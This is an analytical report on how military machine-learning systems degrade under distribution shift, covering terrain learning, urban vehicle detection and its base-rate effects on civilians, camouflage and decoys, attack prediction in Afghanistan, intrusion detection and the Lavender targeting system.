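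Before SALON had driven on any grass, it rated grass as worse than it was, but after 10 seconds of driving on grass, it could tell smooth grass from rough vegetation. With less than a minute of experience, its maps looked better than those from two simpler methods. Sivaprakasam and colleagues then ran each method five times around the same course and counted how often the safety driver had to step in.

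| Method | Interventions on laps 1 to 5 | Total | Average speed per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on shape | 3, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 23 | 4.5–5.2 m/s |
| Terrain classes with hand-set costs | 4, 6, 4, 4, 4 | 22 | 3.5–3.7 m/s |
| Velociraptor, trained beforehand on human driving | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.7–5.1 m/s |
| SALON, lower roughness limit | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3.4–3.9 m/s |
| SALON, higher roughness limit | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 3.8–4.8 m/s |

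A difference between three and four interventions on one course is not meaningful. More importantly, SALON matched Velociraptor after learning from a tiny fraction of the data, although it drove more slowly. SALON's first lap, its worst at both settings, is better evidence of how it handles new terrain than its later laps, which covered ground it had already driven over.

SALON cannot learn about trees in this way, because it would have to hit one. Instead, a person has to click on one tree in an image, and the software then heavily penalizes everything that looks like it. The software also avoids any patch that looks unlike all its reference terrain. These sensible rules could leave the vehicle with nowhere to go in a jungle, where most things might look unlike the reference terrain.

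The vehicle labels only the strip of ground it drives over. *FLINT* (2026) found that the best self-supervised models spread the label from this strip to the rest of the continuous surface. On one outdoor route, on the same day and with the same planner, those models needed fewer interventions than a model trained on human labels.

### Long-range cues from satellite maps

A local map covers only the ground near the vehicle, so a planner may choose an easy track that turns out to be a dead end. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon and the company Field AI, describes a network trained to recognise promising directions beyond the map from camera images alone.

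The team made the training labels from satellite pictures. They ran SALON on recorded drives and used precise GPS to match SALON's local maps to a satellite picture, which let them learn how easy and difficult ground look from above. They then estimated difficulty across the whole picture and marked steep slopes as impassable. From each recorded position, software planned routes to distant goals in many directions and found the furthest visible point on each route. The network learned to pick out the directions of those points in the camera image. It needs no satellite picture in use, which is valuable to a force without satellite navigation or an up-to-date map.

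On five real courses totalling more than 1.5 kilometres, the vehicle needed 16 interventions without long-range cues and 2 with them. The best earlier method, Long Range Navigator, needed 8. With the cues, the total time fell from 504 to 326 seconds. The reason for an intervention could be either imminent danger or a wrong turn with no way through.

The evidence from unfamiliar terrain is weaker because it comes from recorded images rather than autonomous driving. On hand-labelled images from a new environment, the method's precision fell from 0.43 to 0.21 and its recall from 0.35 to 0.24. Long Range Navigator did worse on these images, with a precision of 0.08 and recall of 0.17. The new images also came from a different vehicle with a wider camera view, so the terrain may not explain the whole loss. The method depends on satellite images that match the ground, and the team names tree canopy,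 erosion and the seasons as causes of mismatch. Dense jungle would be especially difficult because satellite images of the canopy show little of the ground beneath it.

### Why a driving model can correct itself

A vehicle's sensors measure jolts and slips as it crosses a patch of ground, so within seconds it has the correct label y, or a good approximation, for the picture x it has just taken. It can therefore correct for a concept shift as well as a covariate shift. For example, if frozen ground thaws beneath an unchanged surface, the pictures stay the same, but the vehicle jolts and slips differently from what the model predicted.

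A target recogniser usually gets no such feedback, because the drone flies on after the recogniser draws a box around a possible tank. An analyst may correct some boxes, and a later strike may confirm a few others, but nobody reports the tanks it missed. Adapting it therefore generally means collecting and labelling new images.

The feedback for a driving model has a similar gap. If the model wrongly rates a meadow as dangerous, the planner avoids the meadow and the vehicle never collects the jolt measurements that would correct the error. Those measurements also cannot teach the model about mines or ambushes, which can occur on smooth roads. Young told AFCEA that detecting and avoiding enemy forces would be a "next-level skill", typically requiring different sensors and algorithms.

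## Dense cities

A detector trained on open ground misses more vehicles in a city because buildings hide them or change how they look. City streets also hold thousands of civilian vehicles, so even a detector with a very low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong detections than right ones. This second problem would arise even if every vehicle looked exactly as it did on open ground. The measurements below of how models transfer between cities and regions come from civilian tasks, although one collection includes war damage in Ukraine.

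### What buildings do to the picture

On open ground, a drone can film a vehicle from far away and see its whole side. In a street, the nearest row of buildings gets in the way. A building of height h hides a strip of ground h/tan θ wide behind it, where θ is the camera's depression angle. The table applies this formula to a camera looking straight across a street 20 metres wide, lined with buildings 20 metres tall.

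| Camera angle | Ground hidden behind the building | Visible width of the street |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 35 m | None |
| 45° | 20 m | None |
| 60° | 12 m | 8 m |
| 75° | 5 m | 15 m |

Buildings block a drone's slanted view of the street, so the crew has to look steeply down. The camera then shows the tops of vehicles, while the detector's training video may have shown wheels, tracks and gun barrels in profile. Looking along the street also avoids the buildings, but parked vehicles then hide one another. A detector trained on whole tanks may have to recognize one from only the turret showing above a delivery van. Tall buildings also block satellite navigation signals, which affects the drone more than the detector.

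When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 20-metre building casts a 35-metre shadow, which can cover the full width of a street. Vehicles in that shadow have much less contrast than vehicles in open desert. If the shadow ends partway along a vehicle, the shadow's edge can look like the edge of an object.

Crowding can cause a different error, in which a detector reports two neighbouring objects as one. Many detectors first produce several boxes for each object, then delete any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. Suppose two lorries, each 16 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, are parked diagonally with their centres 3 metres apart. Upright boxes around them have an overlap of 0.54, so a detector with an overlap limit of 0.5 would delete one box and report one lorry. Some newer designs omit this step. Crowding can also introduce errors into training data. Fang and colleagues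 warn that their method for labelling synthetic aerial images may fail to separate cars that are close together.

### Twenty military vehicles among ten thousand

Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. With M military and C civilian vehicles in the area, its precision is

0.80M / (0.80M + 0.01C)

In the country, 20 of every 100 vehicles might be military. The detector finds 16 of the 20 and flags, on average, 0.8 of the 80 civilian vehicles, so about 95 per cent of its detections are right. If the same 20 vehicles drive into a city, where they are among 10,000, the detector still finds 16 but also flags about 100 of the 9,980 civilian vehicles, so only about 14 per cent of its detections are right.

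| All vehicles | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Precision | Share of all answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.8 | 95% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 9.8 | 62% | 98.6% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 99.8 | 14% | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 16 | 999.8 | 1.6% | 99.0% |

This is pure label shift, with recall and the false-alarm rate unchanged. Accuracy, in the last column, rises as the detections become less reliable, because almost every vehicle in the city is civilian and the detector classifies 99 per cent of those correctly. This is a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure reported on its own.

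If a model detects 80% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones, its ratio of correct to false detections is 80 × M/C, where M and C are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles present. Half the detections are therefore false when there are 80 civilian vehicles for each military one. With 20 military vehicles, that means 1,600 civilian vehicles, which a few city blocks could hold.

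A stricter confidence threshold raises precision but lowers recall. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and recall to 60 per cent, precision in the city would recover to 55 per cent, but the detector would miss eight military vehicles instead of four. Restoring precision to 95 per cent without losing any recall would take a false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in about 12,500. That rate would also be hard to confirm. A test on 1,000 civilian vehicles would probably produce no false alarms, but a detector with a rate of 0.1 per cent would also produce none about a third of the time.

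Fang and colleagues measured a similar effect with civilian cars. They asked two older general-purpose image-captioning models, BLIP2 and Kosmos2, to describe aerial images, and counted a caption that mentioned a car as a detection. In their Utah collection, fewer than 1 in 100 images contain a car. BLIP2 detected cars in 52 per cent of the images that had them, but only 7 per cent of the images it flagged had one. For Kosmos2, the figures were 47 and 17 per cent. Both models had high overall accuracy, which the researchers call deceptive because nearly all the images had no cars.

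### The analyst and the people in the other vehicles

An analyst checking these detections would see about 17 boxes in the country, nearly all of them right, and about 116 in the city, of which 100 would be wrong. Suppose that in both places the analyst approves 95 per cent of the real military vehicles and mistakenly approves 5 per cent of the civilian ones. About 1 approved target in 380 would be civilian in the country, compared with about 1 in 4 in the city, where the analyst would approve about 15 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones.

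Even that assumes the analyst's mistakes are independent of the detector's. They probably aren't, since a lorry half under an awning that fooled the detector is also hard for a person to identify. An analyst used to a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time may also check less closely, as one officer using Maven described doing. An analyst who has just rejected 30 boxes in a row may instead dismiss a real tank.

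The risk to civilians depends on how often the detector looks. If it has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a civilian vehicle on each flight, and its errors are independent from one flight to the next, it will flag about 40 per cent of civilian vehicles at least once in 50 flights. In practice, a detector tends to repeat its mistakes, so it would flag fewer vehicles but flag the same ones repeatedly, such as a water tanker that resembles a military fuel truck. An analyst could mistake the repeated detections for confirmation. The same arithmetic applies to models that judge people by their behaviour, where the targets can be even rarer.

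The example also favours the detector by holding both error rates constant. If hidden vehicles and unfamiliar lookalikes lowered recall to 50 per cent and raised the false-alarm rate to 3 per cent, precision in the city would be 3 per cent. The actual changes in the two rates would have to be measured.

### Satellite models in other regions

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, includes an early and widely used test called FMoW-WILDS, in which a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. Researchers trained a network on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013 and tested it on other places, using images from the same years and from 2016 onwards.

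| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

The training data covered all five regions, including Africa, and the network's accuracy there fell sharply only on the later images. When the researchers replaced half of the training images with later ones, keeping the total the same, the lowest regional score on the later test rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent. Much of the loss therefore came from the training data rather than from harder test images. *WILDS* suggests label shift as a partial cause, because the African images show far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than the rest. It also raises the possibility that African infrastructure changed faster over the period. A force that trains a model on old images of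 a city could have the same problem in that city.

Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, tested object detectors, which are closer to what armed forces use. In one experiment, six detectors looked for 16 types of object in tropical, dry and temperate climates. In two others, they located buildings and labelled them damaged or undamaged, one after floods in India and the United States and the other after four hurricanes in North America. The researchers compared detectors trained in the test area with detectors trained in one other area. The table gives mAP for Grounding DINO, one of the two best detectors. The scores are low partly because this version of mAP also requires very tight boxes.

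| Test images | Trained in the same area | Trained elsewhere | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical climate | 0.129 | 0.075 | 42% |
| Dry climate | 0.108 | 0.100 | 7% |
| Temperate climate | 0.131 | 0.071 | 46% |
| Floods in India | 0.067 | 0.033 | 51% |
| Floods in the United States | 0.313 | 0.108 | 65% |
| Hurricane Florence | 0.393 | 0.174 | 56% |
| Hurricane Michael | 0.242 | 0.093 | 62% |
| Hurricane Harvey | 0.310 | 0.077 | 75% |
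| Hurricane Matthew | 0.033 | 0.012 | 65% |

Models lost about as much performance when moved between hurricanes on one continent as when moved between India and the United States, and more than when moved between climates. The climate rows involve a different task, so this doesn't prove that distance is harmless. Some of the loss between hurricanes is probably due to label shift, because 21 per cent of the training buildings were damaged in Florence and 82 per cent in Matthew.

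The 7 per cent loss in the dry climate may overstate how well detectors transfer to deserts, because the dry training set was also the smallest, with about 43,000 objects against 117,000 and 125,000 for the others. A detector trained on it therefore had less of an advantage on dry images over detectors trained elsewhere. When Al-Emadi and colleagues examined the errors that detectors trained in the tropics made on dry images, the largest cause of lost performance was misclassification. In a city full of lorries, this kind of error can label a civilian vehicle as a military one.

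Performance drops less on simpler tasks. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to name the type of scene in an aerial image. Accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to between 84 and 93 per cent on two other collections, which differed in location, sensor and other respects. Large pretrained models also lose performance. In *EarthShift*, a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner, eight foundation models for satellite images did around 20 per cent worse out-of-distribution, whatever their size or design.

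### From one city to the next

*ShadowTransfer* isolates the effect of changing cities better than most studies. It tests how well networks mark shadows in aerial images of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix, all from the same US government imagery programme. The researchers trained each network on 450 images from two of the cities and tested it on the third. For comparison, they trained the same network on 450 images from the third city, so neither the amount of training data nor the difficulty of the test could explain a gap in performance.

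The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over shadow and background. On the sharper images, four networks scored roughly 75 to 80 when trained locally and 3.5 to 7.8 points lower when trained in other cities. The study also tested eight methods meant to help a network adapt. Of 158 combinations of network, method, city and image resolution, 157 did significantly worse than local training, and the worst lost 28.5 points. Quadrupling the number of images from the other cities, from 225 to 900, narrowed the average gap only from 6.5 to 5.5 points.

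Colour and brightness were not the main cause, since adjusting the test images to match the brightness of the training cities worsened the average score for every network and city. The networks had apparently learned combinations of brightness, texture and layout that were specific to those cities. In the new city, they seldom marked shadows where there were none, but their confidence in real ones fell. The researchers found the same pattern with building outlines in Austin, Chicago and Vienna. A vehicle detector that failed in this way would mostly miss vehicles, and an analyst who saw only its detections would not notice.

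A model can do as badly when moved from one city to another as when moved from desert to city, partly because cities vary so much in their roofs, street widths and vehicles. A street in one city may look less like a street in the next city than like one on another continent. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on pairs of countries, comparing several measures of distance with the accuracy lost when a model moved between them. For ordinary photographs, geographic distance had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the loss, where 1 would be a perfect match, while a measure of how different the pictures were reached 0.71. Models tended to lose less accuracy between nearby countries, but the difference in image content predicted the loss better.

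War damage adds another difference. *BRIGHT* (2025), a worldwide image collection for mapping damaged buildings, includes images from Ukraine in 2022. Models scored 48 to 52 per cent on average overlap when training and test images came from the same events, and below 40 per cent on events absent from training. Every model's score on Ukraine was among its lowest, and *BRIGHT* attributes this to limited or inconsistent patterns of destruction. Shelling may wreck one building and leave its neighbour standing, whereas a flood damages buildings across a whole district in much the same way.

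Scores fell much more steeply in a competition built on this collection. According to *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026), the team that led on held-out images from familiar events had an mAP of 0.513 on those images but 0.069 on two new events. Teams could submit up to 20 times a day against the same held-out images, so some of the original score reflected tuning to them. But the second-placed team's mAP also fell, from 0.267 to 0.148, when it tested its model privately by leaving out a whole event.

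For vehicles, the closest evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who tested detectors trained on New Zealand images, mostly of cars on orderly road networks, on Utah images with sand, rock and more off-road vehicles. All four detectors scored at least 25.7 points lower on AP50 in Utah than the same designs trained there. Training on DOTA, which had more images with cars than the New Zealand set, improved the Utah score for only one of the four. They did not test the direction more relevant to dense cities, from Utah to New Zealand's streets. The loss could well be different in that direction, since a city adds hidden vehicles and lookalikes that open ground lacks. The radar network that scored 22 per cent in urban scenes was trained on open ground, but buildings disrupt radar in ways specific to that sensor.

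## A different enemy

Unlike snow, an enemy may change its vehicles, their appearance or its tactics because a detector has learned to cope with them. A new enemy will also differ from the old one, whether or not it knows about the detector. Either change can happen on terrain that is well represented in the model's training data. Few public measurements come from models used in war, so most of the evidence comes from photographs of military vehicles, civilian stand-ins and attacks on computer networks.

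### Vehicles missing from the list

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes. It typically gives each class k a score a_k and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j)

The sum covers every class on the list, so the probabilities add up to 1 and leave nothing for "none of these". Suppose the list is T-72, BMP-2 and lorry, and an unfamiliar vehicle scores 2, 0 and 0. The classifier labels it a T-72 with 79 per cent confidence. Scores of 10, 8 and 8 would give the same result, because only the differences between scores matter. A vehicle that barely resembles anything in the training data can therefore be classified with as much confidence as a familiar one.

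Developers can make a classifier abstain when an image looks unfamiliar, but this works unevenly. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on radar images of ships, leaving out one type of ship at a time. The best method rated a ship of the missing type as less familiar than a known one 58 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the type and the image collection. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

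Shaya tested a milder version of the problem on the 40 civilian vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR. Shaya trained each network on images from two depression angles and tested it at one of them. Thirty vehicle types had training images at both angles, while the other ten had none at the test angle. Every type had 230 training images, and Shaya rotated the groups so that each type was among those ten once. For comparison, Shaya trained other networks with no images from the test angle.

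| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy when every type is missing | Accuracy on the ten missing types | Accuracy on the other 30 types | Missing-type images assigned to the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At the widest gap, adding steep-angle images of 30 vehicle types cut accuracy on the missing types from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent. The networks assigned 89.5 per cent of the missing types' images to those 30, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. They had apparently learned another shortcut, that a steep view meant one of the 30. An evaluator who tested only the 30 would have measured 68.6 per cent accuracy and missed this failure.

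An enemy's new vehicle poses a different and harder problem. Each vehicle missing from one angle in Shaya's training images appeared from another, so the correct label was among the networks' options. If a vehicle appears in no training image, the classifier has no correct label for it and will be wrong unless it abstains. Armoured vehicles may also be easier or harder to tell apart than Shaya's cars, buses and lorries. Shaya calls the errors confident but reports no confidence scores, so a strict confidence threshold might have removed some of them.

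How much a new vehicle matters depends on how specific the labels need to be. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, filmed a Jeep from a drone and ran three detectors that had no Jeep class on the footage. All three put a box around the Jeep in most frames. Two labelled it as some kind of vehicle, but the third often labelled it as a building. The ground included high desert, which two of the detectors were not built for, so the unfamiliar vehicle may not explain the whole error. The two detectors that labelled the Jeep as a vehicle could be good enough for a force that only needs to locate vehicles, but not for one that needs to tell an air-defence launcher from a lorry.

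### Camouflage on familiar vehicles

Camouflage can make a vehicle hard for a classifier to identify, even when the classifier was trained on that type. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest public test on real military vehicles at the Dutch defence laboratory TNO, reported in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They fine-tuned a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles of 15 types. On new photographs of seven of those types, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 0.866 without camouflage and 0.568 with it.

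Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles were still easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling them apart, since six of the seven types have a similar turret, gun barrel and tracks. In images taken from a drone, camouflage could also stop a detector from finding the vehicle at all, which this test does not measure.

Stein and colleagues then tried to prepare the detector without any real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. They used Qwen, an image-editing model, to draw foliage and nets onto the training photographs. As a control, they covered parts of the photographs with black bars. In both cases, altered images made up a quarter of the training set.

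| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.866 | 0.568 | 0.541 | 0.604 | 0.754 |
| Real plus black bars | 0.875 | 0.626 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.712 |
| Real plus drawn camouflage | 0.877 | 0.699 | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.709 |

Training on vehicles partly covered by black bars recovered about a fifth of the loss, even though the bars look nothing like camouflage, so training on partly hidden vehicles helps in itself. Training on drawn camouflage recovered a little under half of the loss but did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, probably because Qwen had seen few pictures of it. After the team tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, the score for multi-spectral camouflage rose to 0.765.

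The multi-spectral column also covers only four of the seven vehicle types, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Armies buy multi-spectral material to hide vehicles from thermal cameras and radar as well, which a test on ordinary photographs can't assess.

There is much less evidence on added armour and battle damage. Both change a vehicle's shape, and Zhou and colleagues list geometric deformation among the variations that radar recognition must handle. Maven's trouble with wrecked tanks in Ukraine suggests that damage matters a good deal, but doesn't quantify the effect.

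### A change the enemy chooses

A detector's average score over several kinds of camouflage is a poor guide to how well it will do in a war, because the enemy won't use them in the same proportions as the test. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of tanks under one kind of net, 80 per cent under a second and 30 per cent under a third. If the enemy used all three equally, recall would be 67 per cent. If enemy crews noticed that tanks under the third net tended to survive, they would use more of those nets, and recall would fall towards 30 per cent. Bad weather can also lower recall, but the weather doesn't shift towards the conditions the detector handles worst.

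The enemy has poor information, though. Its crews see which tanks survive but not what the detector reported, and a tank may survive because no drone flew over it. Supply also limits which camouflage nets the enemy can use.

The defender can then retrain. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues compare this with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's equipment and the faster side gained an advantage. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, sending out new software takes hours and training people takes weeks. They give no figure for how long it takes to notice the problem, because that depends on luck and on how often someone checks. Noticing may well be the slowest step for a target detector, since analysts don't see the tanks it misses.

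Their radar experiment covers one round of such a contest. The RAND team trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger scenes, where it had an mAP of 0.57. When they digitally added a small, highly reflective object to the centre of each vehicle, mAP fell to 0.32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining with reflectors in place brought mAP back to 0.56, but the team did not test what the enemy might try next. They consider reflectors a poor way to hide, because an analyst can also tell from a bright spot that something man-made is there.

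Researchers have paid more attention to adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to confuse a particular model. The RAND team, which had full knowledge of the detectors, tried these on the Jeep. Patches added digitally cut detection almost to zero. Physical patches worked only at some heights, and not above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The team also calculated that a patch with a 99 per cent success rate would still let the detector identify a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough to track it. This assumes that the result in each frame is independent. Successive frames show nearly the same view, so the detector could easily miss the vehicle for long runs of frames. But the RAND team's broader conclusion, that an enemy usually has cheaper and more practical ways to hide, fits the Dutch results. Foliage cut mAP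 by more than 0.3, and the crews who put it on their vehicles didn't need to know anything about the detector.

### Decoys and disguises

A convincing decoy causes a concept shift. Before the enemy has any decoys, a picture that looks like a tank almost always shows a tank. If the enemy then puts out three good decoys for every tank, the same picture shows a tank only one time in four. If tanks and decoys look identical to a camera, more pictures from it won't help, but a thermal camera might show which ones have warm engines. Public tests of decoys against military models are hard to find. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe how false targets could use up analysts' time, but leave that side of the problem for later research. Armed forces take deception seriously, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et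 al., 2026), recommends that the United States look for ways to use AI in operations that rely on deception.

Reifschneider (2026) suggests one defence in *When appearance and motion disagree*, a study of uncrewed attack boats that approach a ship or port disguised as harmless craft. Adversarial patches on the hull hid a boat from the camera system in up to 29 per cent of attempts but never made the system classify it as harmless. A physical disguise could cause that misclassification, and could also get past a radar check that only confirms a vessel is there.

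Reifschneider therefore tested checks on movement by combining recorded tracks of real vessels with simulated attack runs. When a boat posed as a pleasure craft and headed straight for its target at 15 to 20 knots, a check on its closing speed raised the alarm in 94 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent for a check on the boat's speed alone. The attacker can respond by approaching at an angle, but if the defender uses both checks, the attacker must also stay slow, which gives the defender more time. The drawback is a false-alarm rate of 4.9 per cent overall and 12.3 per cent among pleasure craft.

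An attacker can easily repaint a boat, but the boat still has to reach its target. A model that relies on something the attack requires should stay useful longer than one that relies on appearance or habit. However, this was a simulation with only one kind of attack, and a patient attacker could still get through.

### Predicting attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry, which the US-led headquarters in Kabul ran from 2020 to 2021, predicted insurgent attacks on the government centres of Afghan districts and provinces. Its predictions relied heavily on the enemy's habits. *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024) is the main account. Spahr, a US Army colonel, was chief of staff of the headquarters' intelligence directorate until July 2020, so he is well informed but not neutral.

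With troops leaving, the directorate had fewer informants, aircraft and analysts. Its staff and a commercial contractor trained the model on three unclassified databases of past attacks, then had it monitor 17 commercial sources of geographical data along with news and other public reporting. Satellite images, both optical and radar, proved more useful than social media, which was inconsistent and imprecise. The inputs fell into two groups:

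- **Signs of preparation.** These included movement along old infiltration routes, unusual activity around mosques, religious schools and former staging areas, and markets that closed early because local people expected trouble.
- **Background conditions.** Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40°F (4°C), the moon was less than 30 per cent lit and it wasn't raining. These raised or lowered the estimated risk but could not show that anyone was preparing an attack.

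The model usually issued a warning only when it detected several anomalies together. Each warning was for a specific area, marked out in squares one kilometre across. Analysts then compared the warning with other intelligence. They accepted some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening, to miss fewer attacks.

By October 2020, analysts judged the model to be about 70 per cent accurate. Spahr does not say whether that means it warned of 70 per cent of attacks or that 70 per cent of its warnings were correct. He reports that in testing it responded to more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, mostly with over 48 hours' notice, but he does not say how many warnings were not followed by an attack.

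The length of the warnings matters as well. One covered the provincial centre of Jalalabad for 12 days. If insurgents attack a place at random, once every T days on average, the chance of at least one attack in 12 days is

1 − exp(−12/T)

Where insurgents attack every ten days on average, the chance of an attack within 12 days is 70 per cent. Someone who issued 12-day warnings there without any information would be right as often as Raven Sentry, if its 70 per cent is the share of warnings that were correct. Where they attack every hundred days, the chance is 11 per cent, and being right 70 per cent of the time would be impressive. Without the attack rates, we cannot tell whether Raven Sentry did better than uninformed warnings, or by how much.

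There is also no score for analysts working on the same attacks without Raven Sentry. Spahr argues that the system was valuable because it went through terabytes of data quickly and let fewer people watch more ground. This is plausible, and saving labour would have been valuable in a withdrawal, but it doesn't show whether the system predicted attacks better than analysts did.

The model would have been close to useless against a conventional army. Insurgents lived among civilians who could sense an attack coming and stay away from the market. An armoured division assembles by rail and road, far from those markets, and can be detected by its fuel dumps, field hospitals and bridging equipment. Moonlight matters less to troops with night-vision equipment and artillery. Any signs that still appeared might mean something else. For example, a market near another border could close early for a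 holiday. That would be a concept shift, and the developers would need new examples of attacks to correct it.

Those examples might not exist. The Kabul team had 18 years of public reporting and templates that went back to the Soviet war of the 1980s, and some modern attacks repeated the place, season and even weapons of earlier ones. Few armies have fought the same conventional opponent so often. Even in Afghanistan, the model needed constant maintenance as sources changed, and Spahr expects opponents to learn to trick such systems and corrupt their data. He gives no results for the Taliban's final offensive in 2021, when many districts surrendered after negotiations. That offensive would have been a hard test because the same enemy was behaving differently on the same ground.

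*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an older system, RAID, that used game theory and expert rules to predict an opponent's moves instead of learning mainly from past attacks. In its first experiments, the people playing the enemy attempted nine feints. RAID detected four and the human staff detected three, but nine cases are too few to show a real difference. RAID also had full information about where the enemy's forces were, which no commander has.

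### Attackers on computer networks

Computer security has the longest public record of enemies adapting to machine-learning models, because companies and researchers keep dated samples of attacks. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) notes that malware authors make money by getting past detection, so what counts as malware keeps changing.

In a study requested by the US Air Force, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues at RAND (2024) found that distribution shift significantly limits models used against network intrusion and malware. Training data must be recent as well as high-quality, so developers have less usable data than the size of their archives suggests. RAND recommends dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how quickly performance decays, then using that estimate to set a shelf life after which the model needs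 complete retraining.

Other studies give a sense of the losses. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) used Kyoto-2006+, ten years of traffic to computers set up as bait for attackers, and found that intrusion detectors did worse over time. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) separates several kinds of failure:

| Test | Result |
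|---|---|
| Same collection (CICIDS-2017) | F1 of 0.965 |
| Trained on the 2017 collection, tested on CICIDS-2018 | F1 of 0.606 |
| Trained on the 2018 collection, tested on 2017 | F1 of 0.757, with a false-alarm rate of 19.1% |
| Later traffic, same threshold | 8% of attacks detected |
| Families of attack absent from training | No attacks detected |

On the later traffic, most versions of the detector still tended to score attacks higher than harmless connections. The scores had shifted, so attacks no longer reached the old threshold, and an operator could catch some of them by resetting it. Resetting the threshold is unlikely to help against a kind of attack the detector has never seen. In that test every version missed every attack, yet the published F1 was above 0.998. F1 for the attacks alone would have been zero, so the published score must have given most of its weight to harmless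 traffic, which made up nearly all of the test.

The 2017 and 2018 collections differ in their networks as well as their attacks, so the losses from moving between them do not measure only the attackers' adaptation. They also come from one type of detector, which used only measures of how varied the traffic was.

Malware detectors show a similar decline. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps spanning many years, shows F1 falling as the time between the training and test apps grows, with a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. The detectors mostly failed by missing malware. False alarms stayed low, probably because harmless apps changed less.

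Retraining helps but has drawbacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) found that adding newer apps to the training data reduced, but did not eliminate, the loss of resistance to deliberate evasion. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes a study in which training on disguised malware improved detection of such malware but weakened detection in general. CSET's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* warns that attackers will look for such tradeoffs and exploit them.

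Detection models probably don't decline at the same speed in ground war. A malware author can alter a program in minutes and test it against commercial detectors at home, while an army has to make and distribute camouflage nets. But a security firm eventually gets samples of the malware it missed, and an army often gets no examples of what its models missed.

### Judging people by their routines

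Some models judge individuals by their "pattern of life", meaning their usual movements and contacts. The best known is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly gives each person a risk score. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. If that rate held, Lavender marked up to 3,700 people wrongly.

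According to the officers, those people included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a militant's former phone. One officer said the developers had counted some civil defence workers as militants in the training data. If so, the model was partly reproducing its training data.

War would also have changed what the inputs indicated. A new address or phone may be unusual in peacetime, but most people in Gaza had to leave their homes, and phones changed hands constantly. These signs would have become far more common, and each would have been weaker evidence that someone was a militant. The 90 per cent figure, which is closer to precision than to recall, comes from the first weeks, so it can't show how the model performed as people kept moving.

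The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers, who spoke anonymously, said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. These accounts are hard to reconcile. A published error rate from later in the war would help settle the matter.

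### Language models and named adversaries

A language model that helps staff plan operations might give bolder advice against one country than against another in the same position. The closest published test is a 2025 CSIS benchmark of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. All seven showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

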